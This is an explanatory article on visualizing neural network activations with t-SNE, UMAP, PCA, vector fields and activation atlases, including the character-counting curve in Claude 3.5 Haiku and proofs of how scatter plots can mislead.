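Summed over 1,000 such neurons, the squared differences come within about 10% of 1,000 s² ‖x − x′‖² for almost every pair of images. The distances between weighted inputs are therefore nearly proportional to the distances between images, and t-SNE ignores overall scale. The ReLU then distorts the distances, and three more layers repeat the process, which probably explains why the hit is five points lower than for raw pixels.

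Random weights can't add class structure that the pixels lack. The house-number photographs in SVHN differ in colour, lighting and background, so two pictures of a 7 may have very different pixels, and the untrained perceptron's neighbourhood hit is only 20.94%. The evidence that training had an effect is therefore the increase in neighbourhood hit from before training to after it, rather than a high value alone. This increase is much larger on SVHN than on MNIST.

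The neighbourhood hit also rises with depth, from 52.78% in the first hidden layer of the SVHN perceptron to 67% in the last. Both layers have 1,000 neurons, so layer size doesn't explain the difference. Rauber and colleagues saw the same increase in most of their networks. *Under the Hood of Neural Networks* (2020) confirms it with UMAP for a convolutional network trained on images of old Japanese characters, although two of the ten classes remained split into several groups even in the output layer. In the same study, silencing part of the network's first convolutional layer caused more misclassifications but hardly changed the neighbourhood hit in the hidden layers, so a plot of a hidden layer can fail to show that the network has become less accurate.

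Many of the visual outliers on MNIST were misclassified images that people would also find hard to read, such as a 3 that looks like a 5. In a plot of 2,000 SVHN training images, the convolutional network misclassified only two, one of which was mislabeled in the dataset. Two 7s in the same plot appeared next to the 1s even though the network classified them correctly. Rauber and colleagues take this as a possible sign of overfitting, in which a network fits its training examples in ways that fail on new ones, but they warn against drawing conclusions from so few points.

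### Two clusters for every digit

In the SVHN plots, each digit unexpectedly formed two visual clusters instead of one, most clearly in the convolutional network. When Rauber and colleagues inspected the images behind selected points, they found dark digits on light backgrounds in one cluster of each pair and light digits on dark backgrounds in the other. Hundreds of publications had used SVHN by then, but the researchers knew of none that described this pattern.

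Whether a digit is lighter or darker than its background doesn't affect which digit it is, so the researchers expected networks to do better without this variation. They converted the images to greyscale, blurred them slightly and applied the Sobel operator, an edge filter that replaces each pixel with an estimate of how steeply the brightness changes there. For example, a row of pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8 has steps of 0, 0.6 and 0, and the reversed row has steps of 0, −0.6 and 0. The filter keeps only the size of the steps, so a dark digit and a light digit with the same outline look the same after filtering.

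The perceptron's accuracy was 3.96 percentage points higher on the filtered images, or 1,030 more test images classified correctly. The convolutional network gained 0.65 points, or 169 images. The paired clusters disappeared from both plots, and the neighbourhood hit rose by 9.06 points for the perceptron and 1.43 for the convolutional network. Rauber and colleagues say the convolutional network gained less because it had less room for improvement and because its first layers can already do something similar to edge filtering.

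The plot alone would have been weak evidence, because t-SNE sometimes splits a group that is continuous in the original space, and people who compare two sets of images will usually find some difference between them. The edge filter could have disproved the interpretation, since clusters that reflected two styles of lettering, for instance, would probably have survived the filtering. The gain in accuracy is even stronger evidence because measuring it doesn't involve t-SNE.

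The filter also removes colour and gradual changes in lighting, so the experiment doesn't show that the direction of contrast caused all the extra errors. The convolutional network's small gain may be partly due to random variation between training runs. The network classified nearly 94% of the original images correctly despite the split between bright and dark digits, so Rauber and colleagues seem to go too far when they call this distinction useless to learn on their project page. The network may have learned separate detectors for bright and dark digits. One neuron in its last hidden layer responded mainly to 3s on light backgrounds, which fits this idea.

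CIFAR-10 produced no comparable discovery. Its classes overlap heavily in the plot, with a neighbourhood hit of 53.43%, yet the network classified 78.7% of the same images correctly. The SVHN perceptron had about the same accuracy and a hit of 67%, so one can't infer accuracy from the hit. The output layer calculates a weighted sum of all 512 neurons for each class, and it can use differences that a two-dimensional plot can't show. Most misclassified images were in the central area of the plot, where the classes mix. One car in the middle of the truck cluster looked very much like a truck. Rauber and colleagues conclude that clear separation in a plot means the classes are easy to tell apart, but that overlap doesn't necessarily mean the opposite.

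### Trails and vector fields

Researchers compare plots of successive layers, or of one layer after successive epochs (passes through the training data), to see how a representation develops. Separate t-SNE runs are hard to compare because the same cluster may be on the left in one plot and on the right in the next. Rotating the plots to match doesn't help if clusters have also swapped places. Starting each run from the final positions of the previous one keeps the clusters in place, but later plots have then been optimized for longer, so their clusters may look better separated for that reason alone.

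Rauber and colleagues handled alignment differently for layers and epochs. For layers, they projected the first layer and used the result as the starting arrangement for every layer, so that no layer had an advantage over another. For epochs, they projected all the vectors jointly. The plot has 12,000 points, from 2,000 images at each of epochs 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. A joint projection avoids the alignment problem completely, but it requires vectors with the same number of coordinates, so it can't combine layers of different sizes.

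They then connected the successive positions of each image with a line, called a trail. Thousands of overlapping trails are unreadable, so they used edge bundling, which pulls lines with similar courses together. The colour of a trail shows the class, and its brightness increases with the layer or epoch. Bundling moves the lines away from their true positions, so the bundled trails show the general movement of a group better than the path of any one image.

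Across the four layers of the MNIST perceptron, the clusters stayed in place and became more compact, and only a few trails crossed from one cluster to another. Most of the separation had already occurred in the first layer. Across epochs, the trails of the convolutional network fanned out from a mixed centre into separate classes. t-SNE placed vectors from early epochs in the middle even though it was not given the epoch of each vector, and the same happened on SVHN and CIFAR-10. The project page also reports that the digit 4 separated less well than others and recommends more training examples of it. The recommendation is reasonable but, unlike the edge filter, is not supported by an experiment.

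Cantareira and colleagues found the bundled trails cluttered and replaced them with a vector field, a grid of arrows that show the typical direction and speed of movement at each place in the plot. If αᵢ(t) is the position of image i at time t and αᵢ′(t) is its velocity, the program looks for the field X that minimizes

λ ‖ΔX‖² + (1 − λ) / N × Σᵢ ∫ ‖X(αᵢ(t)) − αᵢ′(t)‖² dt

The first part penalizes abrupt changes between neighbouring arrows, the second measures how far the arrows differ from the movements of the N images, and λ sets the balance between the two. If we ignore the smoothing, the best arrow at any spot is the average velocity of the images that pass through it. For example, three images moving right at speed 1 and one moving left at the same speed give an arrow of length 0.5 to the right. Two images moving in opposite directions at the same speed cancel out and give no arrow.

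A weak field can therefore mean that little moved or that movements cancelled out. On CIFAR-10, the perceptron's last hidden layer changed a great deal during training, but the field was weak because the points moved in all directions. The network's accuracy was only 28% after 100 epochs. On MNIST, the field between the perceptron's layers was weak because the first layer had already separated the digits. Cantareira and colleagues guessed that the other three hidden layers were unnecessary and trained a perceptron with only the first. It reached 98.49% accuracy, compared with 98.41% for the full network. As with SVHN, retraining tested a change suggested by the plot. The result isn't very surprising, though, because MNIST is so easy.

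To make plots comparable, the method deliberately keeps each image near the same place in all of them. A later version, which Cantareira, Etemad and Paulovich (2020), in *Exploring Neural Network Hidden Layer Activity Using Vector Fields*, describe, does this by minimizing the following cost for each plot:

(1 − λ) × (UMAP cost) + λγ × (alignment cost)

The alignment cost is half the average distance between an image's position in this plot and its mean position over all the plots. The program adjusts γ to keep the two costs on a similar scale, and the researchers set λ to 0.1 (this λ is separate from the one in the vector field). Too much alignment hides real changes and distorts the individual plots, while too little leaves meaningless movement. The researchers warn against mistaking the effects of alignment for patterns in the data.

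The later version also finds images whose paths fit the field badly. In an MNIST perceptron with four layers of 256 neurons, one image moved from the centre to the 2s after one epoch, to the 1s after three, and to the 7s after twenty. The accuracy figures for those epochs (92%, 95% and 98%) do not show such detours. The researchers also applied the method to MobileNetV2, an image classifier with over 150 layers, using 1,000 photographs from ten classes. Across the six layers they plotted, the classes separated slowly near the centre and then spread out in the last two. The trails were so cluttered in the middle that the researchers recommend splitting them into several pictures.

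### Activation atlases

A plot of coloured dots can show whether classes separate but not what the activations represent. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) replaced the dots with pictures. They ran one million training images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, through the classifier InceptionV1. A convolutional layer produces an activation vector for each patch of an image, so they chose one patch per image at random, giving one million vectors. They placed the vectors in the plane with UMAP, laid a grid over the plot and averaged the original vectors in each cell. For each average, they then used optimization to generate an image that pushes the layer's activations in that direction.

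Averaging makes a region interpretable because it preserves what the patches have in common and weakens what is peculiar to each. If observations A = (3, 6, 0, 1) and B = (2, 4, 1, 0) from the earlier example are in the same cell, their average is (2.5, 5, 0.5, 0.5). The shared pattern, in which neuron 2 is twice as active as neuron 1, remains at full strength, while neurons 3 and 4, each active on only one observation, drop by half. But if a cell contains A and D = (0, 0, 3, 1), the average is (1.5, 3, 1.5, 1), which is unlike either of them. Cells that are too large can hide features in this way, and the choice of grid size is somewhat arbitrary.

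Each cell is also labeled with the class it supports most. To estimate how much a cell supports a class, the program takes the dot product of each activation vector in the cell with the gradient of the class score, then averages the results. The gradient measures how fast the score rises as each neuron's activation increases. In early layers, the labels are fairly arbitrary because a simple texture supports no class in particular.

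In a middle layer, the atlas shows animal heads in one corner, followed by fur, legs and bare ground, which turns into beaches and open water. Other regions contain text, people and fruit. Earlier layers mostly show textures, and later ones show things close to the output classes. For example, sand and water are separate in the middle layer but merge in a late one, where they support the class "sandbar". Some paths across the atlas are smooth, such as the one from water to rocky cliffs, but Carter and colleagues point out that they don't know what course these paths take in the original space.

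The researchers plotted the activations that matter for "grey whale" and "great white shark", placing them horizontally by the difference in their support for the two classes. One picture on the shark side resembled both a shark's mouth and the red stitching on a baseball, and in the atlas for "great white shark" its strongest label was "baseball". This suggested that the network used the same activations for both, so the researchers pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's answer changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball".

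They then tested sets of ten patches on 1,000 images of the original class. The patches changed the classification to the intended class in about two of five images, or about half if the researchers could choose the best corner and size. Because a patch might work just by covering part of the animal, they also compared each one with a patch of random noise. The baseball's success shows that a person can use an atlas to predict a specific mistake, but the pictures in an atlas may not all be reliable guides to the network's behaviour. The researchers note that some comparisons revealed no such patches, that some of the pictures had no effect as patches, and that they tested only one network.

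An atlas also depends on the images that supply the activations. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the atlases of different layers. Carter and colleagues say it is hard to learn anything by comparing the atlases of two networks, even when the networks differ only slightly.

### A curve that counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, provide the clearest example of a structure in a language model that researchers have both plotted and tested. They studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text whose lines have a limited width, as in source code or old emails. To predict a line break when the next word won't fit, the model needs the number of characters already on the line, but its input is a series of tokens without their character counts.

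The researchers took ordinary prose and wrapped it at widths from 15 to 150 characters. They then averaged the residual stream after layer 2 over all tokens with the same number of characters since the last line break, and applied PCA to the resulting 150 vectors, one for each count. The first six components accounted for 95% of the variance. In the first three, the vectors lie in order of count along a twisting curve similar to a helix.

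Simpler methods would have missed this shape. A weighted sum of the residual stream's coordinates after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), even though the counts lie along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism by fitting such formulas and swapping activations, but made little progress because they were looking for the wrong quantities. Their first clue came from ten sparse features that each respond to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55 or 45 to 65, with usually two active at once. They suspected that these features were pieces of a continuous curve, and then used PCA to see the whole curve.

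Two experiments then tested whether the model uses the curve. In the first, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the activations along the leading principal components in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse where the next token was a line break and hardly changed elsewhere. For comparison, they also removed randomly chosen directions. This test can mislead if other features share the same directions, but they consider this less likely here because the count is active on nearly every token.

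The second experiment changed the count itself. In one prompt with lines of about 50 characters, the current line has 42, and the next word, "aluminum" with its space and full stop, needs ten more. The model therefore predicts a line break. To make the activations represent a different count c, the researchers replaced each activation vector a with

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

where μ₄₂ and μ_c are the average vectors for counts of 42 and c. They did this in three early layers, for the last token and, with a correspondingly smaller count, for the one before it. The substitution changed whether the model broke the line, even when they restricted it to the six dimensions of the PCA plot. This is much stronger evidence than the shape of the curve, because it shows that moving along the curve changes the model's behaviour in the expected way.

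The curve's shape also helps explain how the model compares the count with the width of the line. An attention head multiplies vectors by learned matrices, and the dot products of the results determine which earlier tokens it draws information from. Suppose, as a simplification, that count i and line width k are points on a circle at angles of 2.4° × i and 2.4° × k. Their dot product is the cosine of 2.4° × (k − i), which is highest when i and k are equal. If the head rotates one of the points by 12°, the dot product is highest when k − i is 5, so the head responds most strongly when five characters remain, whatever the line width. If the points lay along a straight line instead, the dot product would be a multiple of i × k, which doesn't peak at any particular difference.

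Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do something similar. They used PCA to plot the vectors for counts and widths together, before and after multiplying them by one head's matrices. The multiplication rotated the two curves so that each count lined up with a slightly larger width. Several heads do this with different offsets. One of them alone gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters, but together they distinguish all the values in that range. In a PCA plot, each head's output is close to a straight line, while the sum of the outputs is a curve with evenly spaced values. The researchers repeated both experiments on the two dimensions of this second curve and got the same kind of result.

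A circle would make exact counting difficult, because a difference of one character barely changes the cosine. The extra dimensions let the curve bend more, which makes nearby counts easier to distinguish without making any vector very long. The bending also causes a ripple in similarity, where vectors for nearby counts are similar, those further apart point in partly opposite directions, and those further apart still are slightly similar again. The researchers reproduced this pattern by taking 150 vectors arranged in a ring, each similar only to its neighbours, and reducing them to five dimensions. Rippling curves may therefore be common wherever a network represents an ordered quantity in few dimensions. Other studies have found similar curves for years, dates and colours. Ripples are not specific to counting, which is another reason the interventions matter.

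The researchers also used their knowledge of these heads to interfere with the model's predictions. Some heads that normally attend from one line break to the previous one also respond to the characters @@, which mark the start of a section in files that list changes to code. Inserting @@ into the aluminum prompt drew the heads' attention away and disrupted the prediction of a line break, which originally had a probability of 0.79. Most of the 180 two-character sequences the researchers tried had only a moderate effect, and the most disruptive were mainly code symbols.

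Open models contain similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) examined 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters and averaged the activations at each position, as in the original study. Three principal components accounted for at least 93.9% of the variance in six of the seven models for which it reports the figure, and for 78.8% in the other, GPT-2. GPT-2 models were also poor at predicting line breaks. The largest, GPT-2 XL, correctly predicted 19.7% of them, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 63.8%. T-Tech suspects that training data matters more than model size.

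In Llama 3.1 8B, the curve makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the line width of 150. The model may adapt the curve to the width, or the curve may have a fixed length. The experiment can't distinguish the two because every document had the same width. The position was easiest to read at layer 5 in Llama and layer 11 in Gemma-2-9B, both later than in Claude 3.5 Haiku. These results show that the curve appears in models from more than one company, but T-Tech only measured activations and didn't change them, so whether Llama or Gemma uses the curve to break lines is still untested.

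## How far a scatter plot can be trusted

Four points on a flat sheet of paper cannot all be the same distance apart. If P and Q are one unit apart, only two positions on the sheet are one unit from both, one on each side of the line PQ, and these are √3, or about 1.73, units from each other. Folding the sheet along PQ can bring those two points closer until they are one unit apart, but this requires a third dimension.

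t-SNE handles equidistant data in an unexpected way. All pairs have the same affinity, so a perfect plot would need equal distances too, and with four or more points the only way to get them is to put all the points in the same place. Li and Mossel (2026), in *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, prove that this is the optimum. They prove a similar result for large random samples from a high-dimensional sphere, if t-SNE uses the same width for every observation: in the best plot, nearly all the points crowd into a tiny region. A reader may never notice, since the program usually stops at a local minimum and plotting software enlarges the picture to fill the frame.

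People mostly use scatter plots to see which points are neighbours, which groups are separate, how far apart the groups are and which points are outliers. A plot can show one of these accurately and misrepresent the others.

### Neighbours

Some false neighbours are unavoidable with any method. If 10,000 observations are drawn at random from a sphere of radius 1 in a space with very many dimensions, a typical pair is about 1.41 apart and hardly any pair is close, because two random directions in such a space are almost perpendicular. In a circular plot of radius 1, the average area per point is only π/10,000, so at least two points must be within about 0.02 of each other. Li and Mossel prove that under any map to a bounded region of the plane, almost every point ends up very close to some observation that is at least 0.2 away in the original space. These false neighbours get closer in the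 plot as the number of observations grows.

Unlike random points on a sphere, activation vectors may vary mainly in a few directions, in which case a plane can show their neighbourhoods much better. Computing the trustworthiness of a particular plot is an easy way to check whether it does.

### Separate groups

In the four-observation example, grouping A with B and C with D gives an average silhouette score of 0.43 on a scale from −1 to 1, which indicates moderate separation.

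Now suppose the layer gains four neurons, each of which outputs √50 (about 7.07) on a different observation and 0 on the other three. Any two observations differ by √50 in exactly two of the new neurons, so every squared distance grows by 50 + 50 = 100.

| | Squared distance from A | With the new neurons | Affinity from A, in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 107 | 0.928 |
| C | 25 | 125 | 0.071 |
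| D | 54 | 154 | 0.001 |

D was 2.78 times as far from A as B was, and it is now only 1.20 times as far. The silhouette score falls to 0.08. The affinities stay the same because

exp(−(d² + 100) / 2σ²) = exp(−d² / 2σ²) × exp(−100 / 2σ²)

and the last factor appears in every term of the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The same width σ still gives the same perplexity. t-SNE therefore works from identical affinities in both cases and can't draw the two datasets differently.

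Bergam and colleagues build their main results on this cancellation. They prove that any dataset with a positive silhouette score has "impostor" datasets with exactly the same t-SNE plots at every perplexity, and that an impostor's score can be any chosen fraction of the original, however small. A plot of two equal groups can have a perfect silhouette score of 1 when the data's score is barely above zero. They also built an impostor of a real genetic dataset with 2,638 cells. The distances between the impostor's points were almost uniform, but its plot was hard to tell from the original's.

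The same construction shows that t-SNE is unstable. Shrinking the differences between the distances in a dataset and adding a constant gives a new dataset that has nearly equal distances but produces the same plots. Any plot that t-SNE can produce can therefore also come from a dataset whose points are nearly equidistant. Bergam and colleagues started from 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by about 1% in various ways, and got very different plots. UMAP was also extremely unstable on these datasets. It doesn't cancel the added constant exactly, but it subtracts the distance to the nearest neighbour and rescales the rest, which has much the same effect. On the genetic impostor, UMAP's clusters moved but looked as separate as before.

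A plot can also make the opposite error and show a single group in pieces. Van der Hoorn and colleagues ran t-SNE on three well-separated groups of 50 points that were already two-dimensional. At a perplexity of 2, each group broke into many small fragments. At 68 the plot showed three clean clusters, and at 149 most of the affinity was between different groups. They also ran UMAP twice with the same settings on 19,029 nerve fibres from a brain scan. One plot showed a class of fibres cut in two by another class, and the second plot showed it whole. The divided class had high recall in the graph that UMAP draws from, so the two halves were linked there and the split arose in the mapping phase.

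### When visible clusters are real

t-SNE ignores a constant added to all the squared distances, which can also be an advantage. If each of d neurons adds independent noise with variance s² to its output, the squared distance between any two observations grows by about 2ds². When the noise is spread over many neurons, this increase is nearly the same for every pair, so t-SNE largely cancels it.

Two round clouds of points in 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 1 in each direction and centres 20 apart, have a silhouette score of only about 0.09. The squared distance is about 2,000 between two points in the same cloud and about 2,400 between points in different clouds. The difference of 400 is still easy to detect, because squared distances within a cloud have a standard deviation of only about 90. t-SNE cancels the 2,000 that all pairs have in common and works with the difference.

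Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018), in *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, turned this into a guarantee. It has two main conditions, which use a small number γ and a typical squared distance b for each cluster:

- Distances within a cluster are fairly uniform. No squared distance is below b / (1 + γ), and each point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of b.
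- Points in different clusters have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log n) times the larger of the two values of b.

With 2,000 observations and γ = 0.1, the second condition requires distances between clusters to be about a third longer than typical distances within them. If this condition holds and no cluster is very small, t-SNE with early exaggeration will almost certainly separate all the clusters. In the resulting plot, two points from the same cluster are at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside the cluster. For round clouds, the necessary distance between centres grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of dimensions, while the radius of a cloud grows as the square root. When the researchers plotted ten clouds whose centres were half a radius apart, t-SNE separated them, but PCA merged them into a uniform-looking mass.

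Linderman and Steinerberger (2017), in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, showed that during early exaggeration the points of each cluster contract exponentially fast into a small ball. Two clusters could contract to the same place, but they consider this extremely unlikely with a random start. Their result is consistent with the existence of impostors because they define clusters by affinities, and an impostor has the same affinities as the original.

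The guarantees have limits in practice. Both analyses use an exaggeration factor that grows with the number of observations, whereas standard programs use 12. Linderman and Steinerberger calculate that the standard settings still meet their conditions up to about 20,000 observations. Both analyses also describe the plot at the end of early exaggeration, and Li and Mossel note that later steps might undo the separation. Long or curved groups are also a problem. In one of Linderman and Steinerberger's tests, the standard settings tangled a simple line of points because sections that started in the wrong places blocked each other.

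Rauber and colleagues' claim that classes clearly separated in a plot are easy to tell apart holds up better than one might expect. An impostor dataset keeps the order of all the distances, so each observation has the same nearest neighbours. A classifier that gives each observation its nearest neighbour's label would therefore make the same decisions on both datasets, although one has a much lower silhouette score. t-SNE also never uses the labels, so while chance variation can produce ten visual clusters, they are very unlikely to match ten classes.

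This argument covers only the observations in the plot. When all distances are nearly equal, a small amount of noise can change which neighbour is nearest, so a new observation may be hard to classify. A network can also separate its training images much better than new ones. The claim is therefore safest for plots of test data, such as most of those Rauber and colleagues show. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (Cashman, Keller and colleagues, 2025) suggests training a classifier on the original data to test whether groups are separable. The classifier can use all the information that the projection discards, and its accuracy on new observations directly measures how separable the groups are.

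### One point that hides two clusters

Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points from two round clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed two clear clusters. When they added one point at the average of the others, the clusters disappeared from the t-SNE plot, while PCA still showed both.

This happens because, in a high-dimensional round cloud, the centre is closer to a typical point than the other points are. If the cloud has a variance of 1 in each of 2,000 directions, a typical point is √2,000, or about 45, from the centre, but √4,000, or about 63, from any other point. The joint average of two clouds is also closer to each point than its neighbours are, provided the clouds are not too far apart. A point at the centre or joint average therefore becomes the nearest neighbour of nearly every other point and takes a large share of their affinity, which leaves less for the links within each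 cluster.

At a perplexity of 1, adding the average of the points to a dataset can hide its clusters completely. For example, one dataset might have all distances equal to 1, and another might have two groups, with squared distances of 1 within a group and 3 between groups. Their silhouette scores are 0 and 0.42. In both datasets, the added average is less than 1 from every original point, which makes it that point's nearest neighbor, so t-SNE assigns it all of the point's affinity. The two datasets then have identical affinities, and t-SNE can't distinguish them. Bergam and colleagues prove this only for a perplexity of 1, but their experiments show similar damage at ordinary values.

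They also tested vectors from the language model RoBERTa for 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. Adding 220 points, each a mixture of a cluster centre and some random articles, halved the silhouette score of the t-SNE plot. A single added point affected UMAP less than t-SNE, but several could considerably change the shape of UMAP's clusters. A researcher could cause the same problem by accident by adding the average activation vector to the matrix as a reference point.

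### Distances between groups

Suppose a layer produces only two different activation vectors, each on 50 of 100 observations. The gap between the two groups in a t-SNE plot doesn't depend on how far apart the vectors are, because multiplying all the distances by a constant changes t-SNE's kernel widths by the same factor and leaves the affinities unchanged.

The gap depends on the perplexity instead. Let t be the ratio of an observation's affinity to a member of the other group to its affinity to a member of its own. In the plane, two points at distance g have an affinity 1 / (1 + g²) times that of two points in the same place, so a perfect plot has

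g = √(1/t − 1)

A perplexity of 60 requires t to be about 0.053, which gives a gap of 4.2. At a perplexity of 90, t is 0.40 and the gap is 1.2. The same data can therefore produce a wide or narrow gap depending on the perplexity.

With three or more groups, the plot may still put the two most similar next to each other, but the points' starting positions also affect the arrangement. The average distances between the original vectors are a better way to tell whether the representations of trucks are closer to those of cars than to those of ships.

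### Outliers

A point far from all the others in the layer may look ordinary in a t-SNE plot. Bergam and colleagues measure how extreme an outlier is by the width of the widest empty strip separating it from the other points, divided by the diameter of those points (or by 1, if that diameter is less than 1). They prove that for large datasets this number can't be much above 3.27 in any finished t-SNE plot, even if it is a million in the data. In their experiments, the value in t-SNE plots was seldom above 0.2.

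The limit exists because t-SNE gives every observation, even an outlier, a minimum share of the total affinity. For 1,000 observations, that minimum is 1/2,000, or 0.0005. Suppose the plot places an outlier at least 10 units from all the other points, which form a group of diameter 1. The outlier's share of the affinity in the plot is then at most 0.00002, or 1/25 of the minimum, so the program pulls it inwards.

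In a dataset of 5,050 financial transactions, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds with the rest, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate. UMAP tends to hide outliers even more, placing them inside clusters where t-SNE leaves them at the edge. Adding about 1,100 outliers to the BBC articles did not noticeably harm the topic clusters in the t-SNE plot, so a clean-looking plot is not evidence that the data are free of outliers. This doesn't affect the visual outliers that Rauber and colleagues examined, because those depend on which neighbours a point has, not on how far away it is.

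### Smooth curves in PCA plots

PCA is more predictable. Rotating the activation space so that the principal components become its axes doesn't change any distance. The squared distance between two observations is then the sum of their squared differences along each component. A PCA plot keeps two of these terms and drops the rest, which can't be negative, so no distance in the plot is longer than the original. An outlier in the plot is therefore at least as far from the other observations in the layer's full activation space.

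The shape of a PCA plot is less reliable evidence, especially if the observations come in a sequence. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that moves by a random step each time. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, each step is almost perpendicular to all the earlier ones, so the path has no overall shape. PCA nevertheless turns it into a smooth curve. After t of n steps, the position along component k is proportional to

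cos(πkt / n)

With θ = πt/n, the first coordinate is proportional to cos θ and the second to cos 2θ, which equals 2 cos² θ − 1. The second is therefore a quadratic function of the first, so the random walk appears as a parabola. The bottom of the parabola is only the halfway mark of the walk, though a reader could easily mistake it for a turning point. The curves closely matched an actual random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions.

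When PCA is applied to a high-dimensional random walk, component k accounts for 6 / (π²k²) of the variance, or 61% for the first and 15% for the second. A high percentage in the first few components is therefore also weak evidence of simple structure. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein applied PCA to the weights of a simple linear model and of ResNet-50, a large image classifier, over the course of training. The variances of the components resembled those of a random walk with a steady drift.

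The same caution applies to activation vectors that form a sequence, for example over layers, training epochs or positions in a text. Six components account for 95% of the variance of the character-counting vectors in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but six would also account for 91% in a long random walk. The evidence for the curve these vectors form therefore comes from the interventions.

### How analysts misread plots

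Cashman and colleagues closely read 71 papers from biology, chemistry, physics and business that include a projection. The most common use of the plots was to compare several clusters, which 65% of the papers did, while 48% interpreted regions or directions of the whole plot and only 7% discussed outliers. Many papers used a plot as an informal test. If groups known in advance looked separate, the writers concluded that the measurements could distinguish them.

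The survey gives no overall error rate, but it describes several recurring mistakes:

- Some writers treated the distance between clusters as meaningful in plots from methods that don't preserve it.
- Some labelled the axes of t-SNE or UMAP plots, or defined groups by the four quadrants, as if the axes had a meaning.
- Some ran statistical tests on the projected coordinates, which uses the same data both to construct the coordinates and to test them.
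- Many papers did not report settings such as the perplexity, so readers can't repeat the projection or rule out that the writers picked the setting with the most convenient result.

Cashman and colleagues also criticize using PCA to find clusters, since clusters in the plot may not be clusters in the original space. Because of PCA's guarantee about distances, a gap between two groups in the plot is real, but either group may be widely scattered, or consist of several smaller groups, in the directions the plot leaves out. The survey excluded computer science, so it doesn't show how often neural network researchers make the same mistakes.

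### Checks that help

Quality measures detect only some of these errors. Trustworthiness and continuity depend only on the order of the neighbours, so they are the same for a dataset and its impostor. They can confirm that neighbours in the plot are real, but they can't detect that the plot exaggerates the separation between groups. Comparing the silhouette score of the original vectors with that of the plot can detect this. In the example with the four extra neurons, this comparison would reveal the fall from 0.43 to 0.08.

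A second check is to repeat the projection. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP with its default settings on 31 datasets, 1,000 times on each of the smaller ones. They aligned the plots and measured the differences between runs, which were much larger for some datasets than for others. On a dataset of circles in three dimensions, even the number of visible clusters changed from run to run, so two analysts with the same data and settings could reach different conclusions.

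However, agreement between runs does not prove that a pattern is real. For one round cloud of points in three dimensions, the median of 1,000 UMAP plots was almost identical to a single plot, and all of them showed dense and sparse areas that came only from chance variation in the sample. Rerunning t-SNE doesn't reveal its exaggeration either, since every run uses the same affinities.

Nylund and colleagues therefore change the data slightly before each run, by adding noise or leaving out some of the observations, and then plot each point at its median position across runs. With 1% or 5% noise, the false structure in the round cloud became weaker, and on average the quality measures hardly changed. With more noise, the plots showed close neighbours less accurately but often scored better on measures of the overall arrangement. They also tried several ways of showing how far each point moved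 between runs, such as drawing an ellipse around it. They leave it to future studies to test which of these help people interpret a plot.

The most direct check is to return to the original vectors. If two points look like neighbours, one can check where each ranks in the other's list of nearest neighbours. If two groups look separate, a histogram of the distances within and between them shows how large the separation is. When Bergam and colleagues displayed the full table of distances for the genetic dataset and its impostor, the difference was immediately obvious.

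When someone first notices a group in a t-SNE or UMAP plot, its silhouette score will tend to be too high, because these methods place observations together when they are close in the plotted sample. A fairer test is to describe the group by its original activations, for instance their average vector, and check whether it is also separate in a new sample.

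## Neurons and sparse features drawn as points

An activation projection compares the rows of the activation matrix, while a neuron projection compares its columns. A neuron projection is a scatter plot in which each point is a neuron and neurons that behave similarly are close together. Rauber and colleagues believed they were the first to draw artificial neurons this way. Researchers now also draw maps of sparse features, but they usually place each feature by its direction rather than its activity, so nearby features have similar directions but not necessarily similar activity.

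### From correlations to positions

Rauber and colleagues compute the correlation rᵢⱼ between the outputs of neurons i and j over all the observations, and convert it into a dissimilarity:

dᵢⱼ = 1 − |rᵢⱼ|

MDS then places the neurons according to these values. The researchers preferred it to t-SNE because they wanted to preserve all the dissimilarities rather than mainly the neighbourhoods. In preliminary experiments, MDS also gave a more coherent arrangement of the neurons that help recognize the same class. That second reason is weaker because it favours whichever method shows the expected pattern.

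In the matrix with four observations, neurons 1 and 2 have a correlation of 1, and neurons 1 and 3 have a correlation of −1, so the distance is 0 for both pairs. Neuron 4 has a correlation of 0 with each of the others, so its distance from all three is 1. MDS can match all six distances exactly by putting neurons 1, 2 and 3 on the same spot and neuron 4 one unit away.

The plot doesn't show that neuron 3 is most active on D, where neurons 1 and 2 are silent. Using the absolute value still makes sense if the map is meant to compare the information neurons carry, because the next layer can reverse a neuron's effect with a negative weight. A neuron that is silent only on 8s is therefore as useful for detecting them as one that is active only on 8s. For a map of what activates each neuron, 1 − r would be better. It places the four neurons on a line, with neurons 1 and 2 at 0, neuron 4 at 1 and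 neuron 3 at 2.

Opposites coincide less often than one might fear. Suppose two neurons are each either on or off, each is on for a share p of the observations, and they are never on together. Their correlation is

r = −p / (1 − p)

If each detector is on half the time, r is −1 and they coincide. If each responds to a different one of ten digits, p is 0.1 and r is only −0.11, so their distance is 0.89 and they stay well apart.

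The measure 1 − |r| also doesn't always behave like a distance. A neuron that adds up the outputs of two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance has a correlation of 0.71 with each of them. It should therefore be 0.29 from each, but the two uncorrelated neurons should be 1 from each other, which is impossible in a space of any dimension. At best, MDS can put the three on a line with gaps of 0.43. Polysemantic neurons are likely to cause such errors.

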